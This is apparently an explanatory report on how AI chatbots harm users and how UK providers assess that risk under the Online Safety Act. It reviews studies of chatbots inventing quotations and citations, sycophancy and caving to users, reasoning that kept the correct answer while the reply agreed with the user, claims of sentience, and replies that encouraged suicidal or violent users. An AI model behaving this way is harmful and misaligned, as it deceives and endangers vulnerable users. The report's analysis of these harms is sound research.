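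*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of news answers by the European Broadcasting Union, the BBC and other public broadcasters, has the best collection of examples. Asked about bird flu, Microsoft's Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Google's Gemini described American tariffs on Canada and Mexico as covering "fentanyl-related items", although according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. In another answer, Gemini credited Radio France with a claim about Elon Musk that came from a satirical programme, and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information.

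Of 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation. Perplexity, a chatbot built around search, invented two quotations and altered a third when a BBC journalist asked it about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham.

Errors like these are probably harder for a user to spot than an invented birthday. The link is often real and the publisher respectable, so only a user who opens the page will find that it says something else.

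Search also seems to have made chatbots less likely to decline to answer. The four assistants in the EBU study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they adopted web search. NewsGuard linked the change to a rise in false answers about the news.

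### Error rates in chatbots that people use

For the EBU study, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a shared set of 30 news questions, in 14 languages, in May and June 2025. They reviewed 2,709 answers.

A newer study tested seven chatbots on questions about voting. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it before the American midterm elections of November 2026, as McQue (2026) reported for the public radio network NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026), writes in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers copied common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to the chatbots for 63 close races. They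 had collected 151,872 answers by late October and calculated error rates from a sample taken that month. The finished study covers 312,734 answers, as Gardner and Chambers (2026) announced in December in *Page Gardner and Tim Chambers Talk AI in the Midterms*.

*Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes NOHARM, a study led by doctors and computer scientists at Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco. It compared models' advice on 100 clinical cases with a benchmark developed by 29 doctors. In June, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reported the results of a separate test that put medical questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

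| Test | What counted against the chatbot | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| News, May–June 2025 (EBU) | Any significant problem | 45% of answers |
| News, May–June 2025 (EBU) | A significant problem with accuracy, including quotations | 20% of answers |
| Voting logistics, October 2026 (Gardner) | A stated fact that was wrong or outdated | 13.9% of answers |
| Voting logistics, October 2026 (Gardner) | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% of answers |
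| Clinical cases, 2026 (Klaus and MacCarthy) | Potential for severe harm | 8.9% of answers (GPT-5.5) to 24.5% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Medical questions, 2026 (Houston) | A "highly problematic" answer | A fifth of answers |
| General knowledge, GPT-5.5, 2026 (Live in the Future) | A wrong answer instead of an admission of ignorance | Nearly nine in ten of the questions not answered correctly |

The EBU's 45% is the figure most likely to mislead, because it includes missing context and poor sourcing as well as false statements. Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, also raises the figure. The 20% for accuracy is closer to what most people would call a falsehood rate, and it hardly differed among the four assistants. But it is now old, and answers to the BBC's own questions hint that accuracy is improving. BBC journalists had run a similar test six months earlier,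 and between the two rounds the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%.

In the voting study, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of the testing went through its developer interface, where some of its safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared that interface with the website and found similar answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story. The objection is fair in principle, and the comparison partly answers it, although the nonprofit made that comparison itself.

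### Why the rates don't compare

GPT-5.5 has the best health score in the table but also a hallucination rate of almost 90%. Both figures can be right, because the health study measured potentially dangerous advice as a share of all answers, whereas the knowledge test calculated its rate only from questions the model did not answer correctly.

Error rates can differ almost as widely between studies of the same subject. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) described a review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots, which got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. Gardner's figure was 13.9%. Nix's figure includes incomplete answers, and Wilkins's is the worst rate in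 the review, not an average. A voter guide also gives a chatbot many more chances to be wrong than a question about one deadline.

Testers could also raise or lower the overall rate of problems substantially by changing the mix of questions. In the EBU study, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

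The wording of the EBU's questions also made them a harder test than ordinary use. Its journalists began their questions with a request to use their own organisation's sources where possible, which most users wouldn't do. Naboulsi found that post-trained models invent more citations when asked for them, so the request may have produced some of the bad sourcing the study recorded.

A comparison is most reliable when one team asks the same products the same questions at two times, as the BBC roughly did. It is much less reliable to compare the 2026 voting figure with the 2025 news figure and conclude that chatbots have improved by a third.

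### How a falsehood hurts the user

A misspelt name and a lethal dose count equally in an error rate unless the tester weights them differently. The effect of a false answer depends largely on whether the person acts on it, and many people are inclined to. The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

Wrong instructions do the most direct damage. In one of the voting study's examples, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. People who rely on a date that is too late can lose their chance to vote. Sam's invented law was, in effect, a wrong instruction too. Advice can also do harm by leaving things out. Klaus and MacCarthy describe medical answers as dangerous when they are inaccurate or incomplete, and a fact-checker might find nothing false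 in an incomplete answer.

Some falsehoods concern a real person. ChatGPT told a Canadian broadcaster's journalist that Justin Trudeau had called American tariffs a "stupid trade war", words that the broadcaster could not find in any source. In another answer, it attributed a minister's remark to Volodymyr Zelensky. Such falsehoods mostly harm someone outside the conversation who may never hear of them, which makes it hard to decide who should be legally responsible. They can also harm the user. If a chatbot wrongly told Sam that a particular teacher had once been suspended, he would have one fewer adult to talk to.

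Invented sources make other falsehoods harder to doubt, as the title and year of Sam's law did. In Naboulsi's experiments, asking for a source, as users are usually advised to do, sharply raised the rate of invented citations in post-trained models. The increase was 47.8 percentage points larger than in models that had only been pretrained. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so the extra length wasn't the main reason. Users who ask for a source therefore need to open it as well.

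The chatbot can also falsely claim to be human, to have a professional licence, or to have alerted someone. Suppose Sam's chatbot had answered his last message by saying that it had let the school know and that somebody would ring him in the morning. People often write sentences like that, usually after doing what they describe, so it is a likely continuation of the conversation. But unless the provider had connected the chatbot to a system that sends messages, the school would not have been told. Sam might have put his phone down and waited for the call, so a reply that seemed kind could have done more harm than a refusal.

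When a chatbot claims to be human or licensed, it is often because the provider, or whoever made the character, wrote a false premise into the system prompt, and rare facts have little to do with it. For example, if the prompt tells the model to play "Dr Lee, a counsellor with twenty years' experience", and a user asks whether Dr Lee is qualified, "yes" is the reply that fits the character.

Providers can catch a chatbot's false claims about itself more easily than its errors about, say, people's birthdays. A provider knows that its chatbot is not a person and has no licence, and its records show whether the software sent a message to anyone. Claims to be conscious, which can come up in long conversations, are harder to check. The news, voting and health tests scored what chatbots said about the outside world, so they don't measure how often chatbots make false claims about themselves.

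## How does a conversation grow more harmful as it continues?

Sam's chatbot invented a law and then mostly agreed with him, and each agreement made the next one more likely. Researchers have recently begun to measure how strong that effect is and how much it changes what users believe.

### Why one agreeable reply leads to another

Because the model continues the whole conversation, the same message can get very different replies. If Sam opened a new chat, with no saved memory, and wrote that nobody else understood him, the chatbot might well ask what had happened. On Thursday he writes it after several days of blaming his friends, with the chatbot backing him up, so the reply that best fits the conversation is one that backs him up again.

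Most chatbots tend to agree with users from the start. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user's question involved deception or something illegal.

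Training probably accounts for much of this. Developers train their models partly on which replies people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, typically because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

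A model that gives in when a user disputes its answer seems to use many of the same internal components as one that agrees with an opinion the user states at the outset. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads, components of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers swapped the activity of individual heads between the points before and after the user disputed a correct answer, and measured how much each swap changed the model's choice. Of the ten heads with the largest effect, eight were also in the top ten when the user gave an opinion and asked the question in a single message. The conversation tested had only two rounds, so the result can't rule out a different process after two hundred.

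A model's replies also tend to stay consistent with its earlier ones. In ordinary writing, someone who has just called a plan brilliant seldom calls it nonsense two lines later, so a model is unlikely to produce such a reversal. This consistency is usually useful, but it also means that one bad reply makes another more likely. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites an earlier test, SycEval, in which models that had given in to a user often went on agreeing in later turns.

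A user can end up badly mistaken without hearing a false statement or reasoning badly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's theory when it should draw them from the world. Suppose a user is guessing the rule behind a list of numbers, and thinks it equally likely that the rule allows only even numbers or allows any number. An even example is twice as probable under the even-only theory, so each one doubles the odds in favour of that theory. After five even examples the odds are 32 to 1, and a perfectly rational user is 97% sure that the rule allows only even numbers.

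If the true rule allows any number, five examples chosen at random would include an odd one 31 times out of 32, which would disprove the user's theory that the numbers must be even. A sycophantic chatbot supplies only even ones, and the user mistakenly assumes that they are a fair sample. In the accompanying experiment, 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model grew more confident in their theories by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, though individuals varied a great deal. Sam's chatbot could have done much the same by bringing up every slight he had mentioned and none of the kindnesses.

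### How far current models give way

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested how a chatbot responds when a user refuses to drop a mistaken belief. A second language model played the user. After reading each reply, it chose one of 24 tactics and wrote a new one-sentence challenge, for up to 25 turns. Half the questions rested on a false factual claim and half on a stereotype. The chatbot "collapsed" when it asserted the false premise in its own voice and without conditions, so vague or half-hearted replies did not count.

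| Model | False facts: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model never answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, so its own scores are slightly less trustworthy. A human checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 88.

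These totals show that a five-turn test misses many failures, but they don't show that a model weakens as the argument continues, because a cumulative total can never fall. Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed on 42 of the 100 false facts in the first five turns, but on only 4 of the 30 that it was still defending after turn 15. Perhaps those 30 were the facts it had learned best. A longer argument also gives a model more chances to yield, which would be enough to produce the pattern in the table even if no turn were riskier than the one before.

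Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. In 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed, this reasoning still contained the correct position, so the failures were often not due to a lack of knowledge. DeepSeek V4 Pro disagreed for eleven turns with a user who believed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and then agreed. Its reasoning had described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Emotional appeals were the simulated user's most effective tactic, and the model's position weakened in 44.3% of the turns that used one. Real users who are upset make such appeals without meaning them as a tactic.

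Still, this simulated user was instructed never to concede, and few people argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used conversations closer to ordinary use. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they liked, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without each student's history, and compared how readily the replies took the user's side.

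For three of the models, a short profile of the user, like those a memory feature stores, increased agreement the most. Agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the students' real conversations and 15% more agreeable with synthetic conversations unrelated to the students. A long history made most of the models tested more sycophantic, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the conversations or the profiles.

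### The chat logs of nineteen people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is the largest close study of conversations that went badly wrong. Nineteen people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically shared their logs, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Many belonged to a support group for such users, and journalists referred others. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. Two people's logs make up nearly half of the messages.

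Some of the conversations began innocently. One user who was writing a screenplay became attached to a recurring character, had the chatbot play that character and fell in love with it. Another became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, while the chatbot compared them to famous geniuses. When one user's test of an idea failed, the chatbot said that it was only the first phase. One of the nineteen users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

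The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, drew up 28 codes to label behaviour in individual messages. Codes for the chatbot include praising the user, claiming to have feelings and dismissing contrary evidence. Codes for the user include expressing a delusional belief, romantic interest or suicidal thoughts. "Delusional" here describes a belief that is wildly implausible by ordinary standards and apparently sincere, and is not a diagnosis.

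There were too many messages to label by hand, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled them. It scored each message from 0 to 10 on each code, using the previous three messages as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for those about harm. To check the results, human raters labelled 560 messages, 20 per code, without seeing the model's labels. The model's labels matched the human majority's 77.9% of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.57 between the model and the human majority. It was only 0.61 among the human raters, so part of the difficulty lies in the task itself.

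On average across participants, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, but that category is broad and includes general reassurance and restating what the user has just said, which a good listener also does. A more telling figure is the 37.5% of chatbot messages that gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how much higher these rates are than in harmless conversations.

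After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations also tended to continue for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

The result means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. The analysis compared messages at the same relative position, and if one message at the halfway point has twice as much still to come as another, it belongs to a conversation twice as long. Romantic messages may prolong the conversation, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to reach them.

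The replies to people in danger are the most disturbing part of the study. Two researchers read every message that software had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The table gives the share of these messages that received each kind of reply within the next three messages. One message could receive more than one kind.

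| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm, or refused to help with it | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged the harm, or helped with it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

(One sentence in the paper gives 17% for encouragement of violence, but its figure and the team's own summary both give a third.)

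These percentages could be quite inaccurate. The researchers confirmed the users' messages by hand but relied on the machine's labels for the chatbots' replies. In the validation sample, human raters upheld only three of the ten replies the machine had marked as helping with violence, and only three of the ten it had marked as discouraging violence. They upheld more than nine in ten for romance and for claims of sentience. Most of the suicidal messages also seem to come from very few people, since only three participants wrote more than four of them. Still, some chatbots did encourage users who talked of killing. The paper quotes one suggesting that a user first try to resurrect his AI girlfriend and then take revenge.

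### A model of influence in both directions

Counting messages can't show whether the chatbot was leading the user or following. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a paper that the team has since revised, used the logs of nineteen such users to estimate who influenced whom. For each message they kept a single fact, whether it endorsed a delusion. They then predicted each message from the ones before it, along four pathways:

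- belief reinforcement, from the chatbot's messages to the user's;
- belief mirroring, from the user's messages to the chatbot's;
- belief entrenchment, from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones;
- self-consistency, from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones.

Each pathway has a strength, β, and a rate of decay, λ. The model works in log-odds. A probability of 7% means odds of 7 to 93, and the natural logarithm of 7/93 is about −2.59. Influences simply add up on this scale, which makes them easier to handle than percentages. For a chatbot's reply, the equation is:

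log-odds of a delusional reply = α + β(mirroring) × z(mirroring) + β(self-consistency) × z(self-consistency)

Here α is the baseline, and each z is a running total of past delusional messages along that pathway. The total changes at each turn by this rule:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

The term u counts delusional messages since the last update. For self-consistency, u is 1 if the chatbot's previous reply was delusional and 0 if it wasn't. Each update multiplies the total by e^(−λ), so an old message's influence keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The half-life, ln 2/λ, is the number of turns it takes for that influence to halve.

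Self-consistency is the best example. The fitted values are close to a baseline of 7%, a strength of 1.28 and a half-life of 2.5 chatbot turns, which means 76% of the influence remains after each turn. Suppose the chatbot has just produced its first delusional reply. Adding the full 1.28 to −2.59, the log-odds of the 7% baseline, gives −1.31, or a 21% chance that the next reply will also be delusional.

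That figure is slightly too high. According to the appendix, the decay applies before the next reply, not after it, so only 76% of 1.28, or 0.97, is left by then. The log-odds are −1.62 and the chance is 17%. If the chatbot then stays sensible, the chance falls to 14% on the following turn and 12% on the one after. (A delusional message from the user immediately before the reply does raise the chance to about 21%, but that is mirroring.)

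The effects of repeated messages add up because each new message arrives before the effect of the last has faded. After two delusional replies in a row, z is 0.76 × (0.76 + 1), or about 1.34, which adds 1.71 to the log-odds.

| Delusional chatbot replies in a row | Chance that the next reply is delusional |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 52% |
| A very long run | About 81% |

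The table leaves out the user's influence. On the chatbot's figures alone, the chance that one delusional reply would lead straight to three more is only about 2% (17% × 29% × 42%). Delusional messages from the user make such runs much more likely. After three delusional replies, the chance of a fourth is at least 72%, rather than 42%, if the user's latest message is also delusional. These figures are for a typical participant, and in the model both the baselines and the strengths of these effects vary from person to person.

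Mehta and colleagues also calculated how much influence had built up at each point in the real conversations. A log-odds increase of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by 1.65. An increase of 2 multiplies them by 7.39, which would raise a 7% probability to about 36%. The last column shows the number of messages by the target speaker over which a pathway's influence remained detectably correlated with its earlier level.

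| Pathway | Average influence (log-odds) | Messages with odds up at least 1.65 times | Messages with odds up at least 7.39 times | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 0.38 | 30.3% | 0.8% | 9 messages |
| User to user | 0.39 | 28.3% | 2.8% | 10 messages |
| User to chatbot | 0.24 | 12.5% | 3.2% | 4 messages |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.09 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 17 messages |

Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots. Chatbots had a longer-lasting effect on users, but their effect on themselves was by far the largest and most persistent. Most discussion of these cases blames sycophancy, which the researchers divide into mirroring and reinforcement. If they are right, a chatbot that stopped flattering users could still prolong a delusion it had already endorsed, and recovering from a bad reply matters as much as avoiding one. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) have since turned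 to measuring delusion-linked behaviour in chatbots in *DelusionEval*.

To test whether chatbots influenced users, the researchers fitted a second model without the chatbot-to-user pathway. In this one-way model, a chatbot can echo a user's delusion, but this does not affect the user's beliefs. The researchers compared the models using a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how probable each model makes the messages people wrote and adjusts for the number of parameters, because a model with more parameters always fits at least as well. The two-way model fit substantially better.

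The model assumes that all influence resets to zero when a new conversation begins. This looks doubtful for today's products, because a chatbot with memory doesn't start afresh, and the students' data suggest that this matters. The estimates may well be too low for someone like Sam, who comes back every evening.

### Do chatbots cause delusions or only shape them?

Sceptics argue that vulnerable people have always built the technology of the day into their delusions. Some believed that radio or television presenters were talking about them, and nobody concluded that broadcasting had made them ill. On this view, the chatbot provides the subject of the delusion, such as an awakened machine or a suppressed discovery, and the person would have become unwell anyway. Psychiatrists have also long known that contradicting a delusion does not treat it effectively, so a franker chatbot might have made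 no difference.

The comparison with television is weaker than it first appears, because a chatbot takes up the person's own idea, develops it and asks whether to go further, while a presenter doesn't answer the viewer. Jain and colleagues mention one ChatGPT user who spent 300 hours in a conversation and came to believe that he had found a new mathematical formula. It seems unlikely that a radio could have sustained that belief for so long. Even if contradiction rarely cures a delusion, endorsement may still be harmful. But these arguments are about what is plausible, and researchers can't settle the matter from the logs.

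All nineteen people believed that a chatbot had harmed them, so the sample leaves out anyone who talked to one in the same way and came to no harm. It therefore can't be used to estimate how common such spirals are, or to tell which features of a conversation separate the bad cases from the rest. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had gone through such a spiral. First-hand accounts help show what the experience is like, but people are often poor judges of what caused their own beliefs.

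The evidence also comes largely from an older model. Of the messages where the model is known, 81% involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The smaller number of conversations with GPT-5 still contained sycophancy and delusions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, also found substantial levels of harmful behaviour in updated models. The problem probably persists in newer models, but the fitted strengths and half-lives may differ, so they need checking before anyone applies them to a different chatbot.

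A more basic limitation of the statistical argument is that the two-way model shows only Granger causality, which means that past values of one variable improve predictions of another beyond what the other's own past allows. A falling barometer helps predict storms in this way but doesn't cause them. Similarly, something outside the logs, such as a sleepless night or a lost job, could drive the messages on both sides.

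Errors in the labels could produce a similar illusion. In the validation sample, human raters disagreed with about a third of the machine's "delusional" labels on user messages, and the machine missed a fifth of the user messages they judged delusional. The label on a user's message is therefore an unreliable guide to the user's beliefs. Because the chatbot's reply tends to mirror the user, it provides further evidence of those beliefs, and would help to predict the user's next message even if it had no effect on the user. The machine also read the three preceding messages, so a wild reply from the chatbot might have made it more likely to label the user's next message as delusional. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as error-free, and describe their results as consistent with a causal account, not as proof of one.

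The one-way model is probably too simple, but that doesn't establish that the chatbots made anyone delusional. An intermediate position fits the evidence better. Delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population, and whether they become a clinical problem depends mostly on how strongly people hold them, how much time people spend on them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot that is always available and always seems interested could make an existing belief stronger and more absorbing without having caused it. Courts may care a good deal about whether the chatbot caused the belief or strengthened it. The distinction matters less to a provider assessing risk, because the conversation left the user worse off either way.

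It would be unethical to try to induce delusions in an experiment, but a provider could ethically test whether a less sycophantic version of its chatbot helps prevent them. It could give that version to a random half of its users and compare how the two groups' messages changed. Sudden changes to a model might provide some of the same evidence, because they have nothing to do with how any individual user is feeling. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, one developer interface behaved in completely the opposite way when they retested it two months later.

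### Experiments that randomised real users

Researchers have studied milder outcomes by randomly assigning people to more or less sycophantic chatbots. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict and to repair the relationship.

The size of that effect depends on the comparison. In the live experiment, described in the 2025 preprint of the same title, 800 participants each talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the reverse. Some of the difference may therefore come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people,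 and found that one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. The two studies measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the second is a reason for caution about the first. However, the preprint also reports that leading commercial models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic version did, so that version wasn't an exaggeration.

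Two trials lasted long enough to look for gradual change. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The trial randomly assigned each person a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation. Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and emotional dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Conversations on personal topics made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

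Participants decided for themselves how much to talk, so the trial can't show whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people talk to chatbots more. It also didn't vary how sycophantic the chatbot was.

In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people, a sample that matched the American census, to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day. At the end, people in the sycophantic group were almost as inclined to take a problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

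The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real social life, scoring 5.51 against 5.70. Both differences are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers preregistered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so that result needs repeating. The groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people. The sycophantic chatbot seems to have made human company slightly less rewarding by comparison, without making people withdraw from it within the three weeks.

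A small average effect does not rule out serious harm to a few people. If one user in a thousand were at risk of a spiral, a trial of this size would have included only one or two such people across its four groups, and they would barely have changed the average. The design also removed much of what makes a conversation escalate. Participants talked on alternate days about topics from a list, and the software wiped the history after each conversation. Even without that history, people in the sycophantic group felt better understood by their chatbot as the weeks went by.

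## How can a provider assess the risk of harmful conversations?

Trials are usually too small to detect rare harms, so a provider also needs evidence about its own users. The Online Safety Act already requires providers of regulated services to assess risks to their users, but the assessment method suits social media and search engines better than chatbots.

### Ofcom's four steps

Under Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2024), the provider first identifies the kinds of illegal content it must assess. The guidance listed 17, including terrorism, fraud and encouraging suicide. Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026) raised the number to 18 in June by adding cyberflashing (sending someone unwanted pictures of genitals), and put serious self-harm in the same category as suicide. The provider also works through a Risk Profile, a list of features, such as livestreaming or anonymous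 accounts, that Ofcom's evidence links to particular harms.

The provider then rates each kind of content as a negligible, low, medium or high risk, based on how likely it is and how much harm it could do. The rating should reflect the service as it runs with its current safeguards. Every provider should use complaints, user data and past incidents as evidence. Large providers, and those with several risk factors for a harm, should also use evidence such as product tests and the views of independent experts.

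In the third step, the provider chooses safety measures, usually from Ofcom's codes of practice, and records its decisions and reasons. In the fourth step, it reports the findings to its management, monitors whether the measures work and reviews the assessment at least once a year. If children are likely to use the service, the provider also needs a second, separately recorded assessment of content that is harmful to children. Ofcom's draft guidance on that assessment used the same four steps.

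A provider must reassess the risks before it makes a significant change to an existing service, but it has three months from launch to complete the first assessment of a new one. Children could therefore use a new chatbot for up to three months before its provider has finished assessing how it might harm them.

### Questions designed for posts

Section 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lists what the provider of a user-to-user service must consider when assessing the risk of illegal content, and section 11 does so for content harmful to children. Sections 26 and 28 are the equivalent sections for search services.

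| What the provider must consider | Sections | Fit with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| How easily, quickly and widely content may spread | 9, 11 | Poor, because a private reply doesn't spread |
| Features that let adults find or contact children | 11 | Poor, because no adult need be involved |
| How the service indexes, organises and presents search results | 26, 28 | Good for a summary of web pages, poor for a reply written without a search |
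| The number of child users in different age groups | 11 | Good, if the provider knows its users' ages |
| Features that affect how much children use the service | 11 | Very good, since memory and personas may both do this |
| How the design and business model raise or lower the risk | All four | Good |

Spread is the measure least suited to chatbot conversations, as Rei-Anderson's criticism of the Act suggests. A message doesn't need to spread, because the same model may be writing something similar to thousands of other children in private. It would be more useful to estimate how many users are likely to receive such a reply and how vulnerable they would be at the time.

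A conscientious provider can still use the method to assess an escalating dialogue. Spread is only one factor in section 9, which also covers the different ways people use a service. Ofcom tells providers to look beyond individual pieces of content, and accepts that potentially severe harm can justify a medium or high impact rating even if it would affect few users. In June it added that providers with messaging features must assess the risks from cumulative or repeated interactions. That remark was about people messaging each other, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot.

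Little in the method prompts a provider to think this way. A company could answer every question in the 2024 Risk Profile without mentioning that it runs a chatbot. If it answered that children use the service, the profile would direct it to grooming and child abuse images. The guidance also says that more risk factors ordinarily mean a higher likelihood of harm, so a chatbot with few social features may look safer than it is.

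Campaign groups asked Ofcom to add generative AI to the Risk Profiles, but it declined for the time being. It said a proper update would have to cover many kinds of harm and would have delayed the changes on self-harm and cyberflashing. However, it added research on chatbots to the suicide and self-harm chapter of its Register of Risks, the longer review of evidence behind the profiles. That chapter is a better starting point for a chatbot provider than the questionnaire.

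Gaps in the codes of practice matter too, because the law treats a provider that adopts every applicable measure as complying with the related duties. If risks remain, Ofcom only encourages the provider to do more. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists the changes to four codes and the new code on proactive technology that Ofcom submitted on 16 November 2026.

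Under the changes that Murray (2026) described to Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, services would use software to find terrorist material and child abuse images, including images that nobody has identified before. They would also ban users who generate, share or upload child abuse content, which could affect people who make such images with a chatbot. None of the measures the minister described deals with how a chatbot behaves over a conversation. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they can't be in force before mid-January 2027.

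### How many users show signs of danger

The likelihood of harm depends first on how many vulnerable people use the chatbot, and large providers know most about this. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some users more than once.

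ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. On that base, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000, every week.

It is hard to tell from a weekly rate how many different people show these signs over a year. The yearly figure for suicidal planning would also be 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week, and would approach 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if they were different people each week. The actual figure must be between the two, and a provider could find it by counting distinct accounts over the year.

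In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) had a Claude model rate about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Roughly one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a far-fetched belief. About one in 2,500 showed severe reliance or dependency. A service with similar users and a million conversations a day would have about 770 of the first kind and 400 of the second each day.

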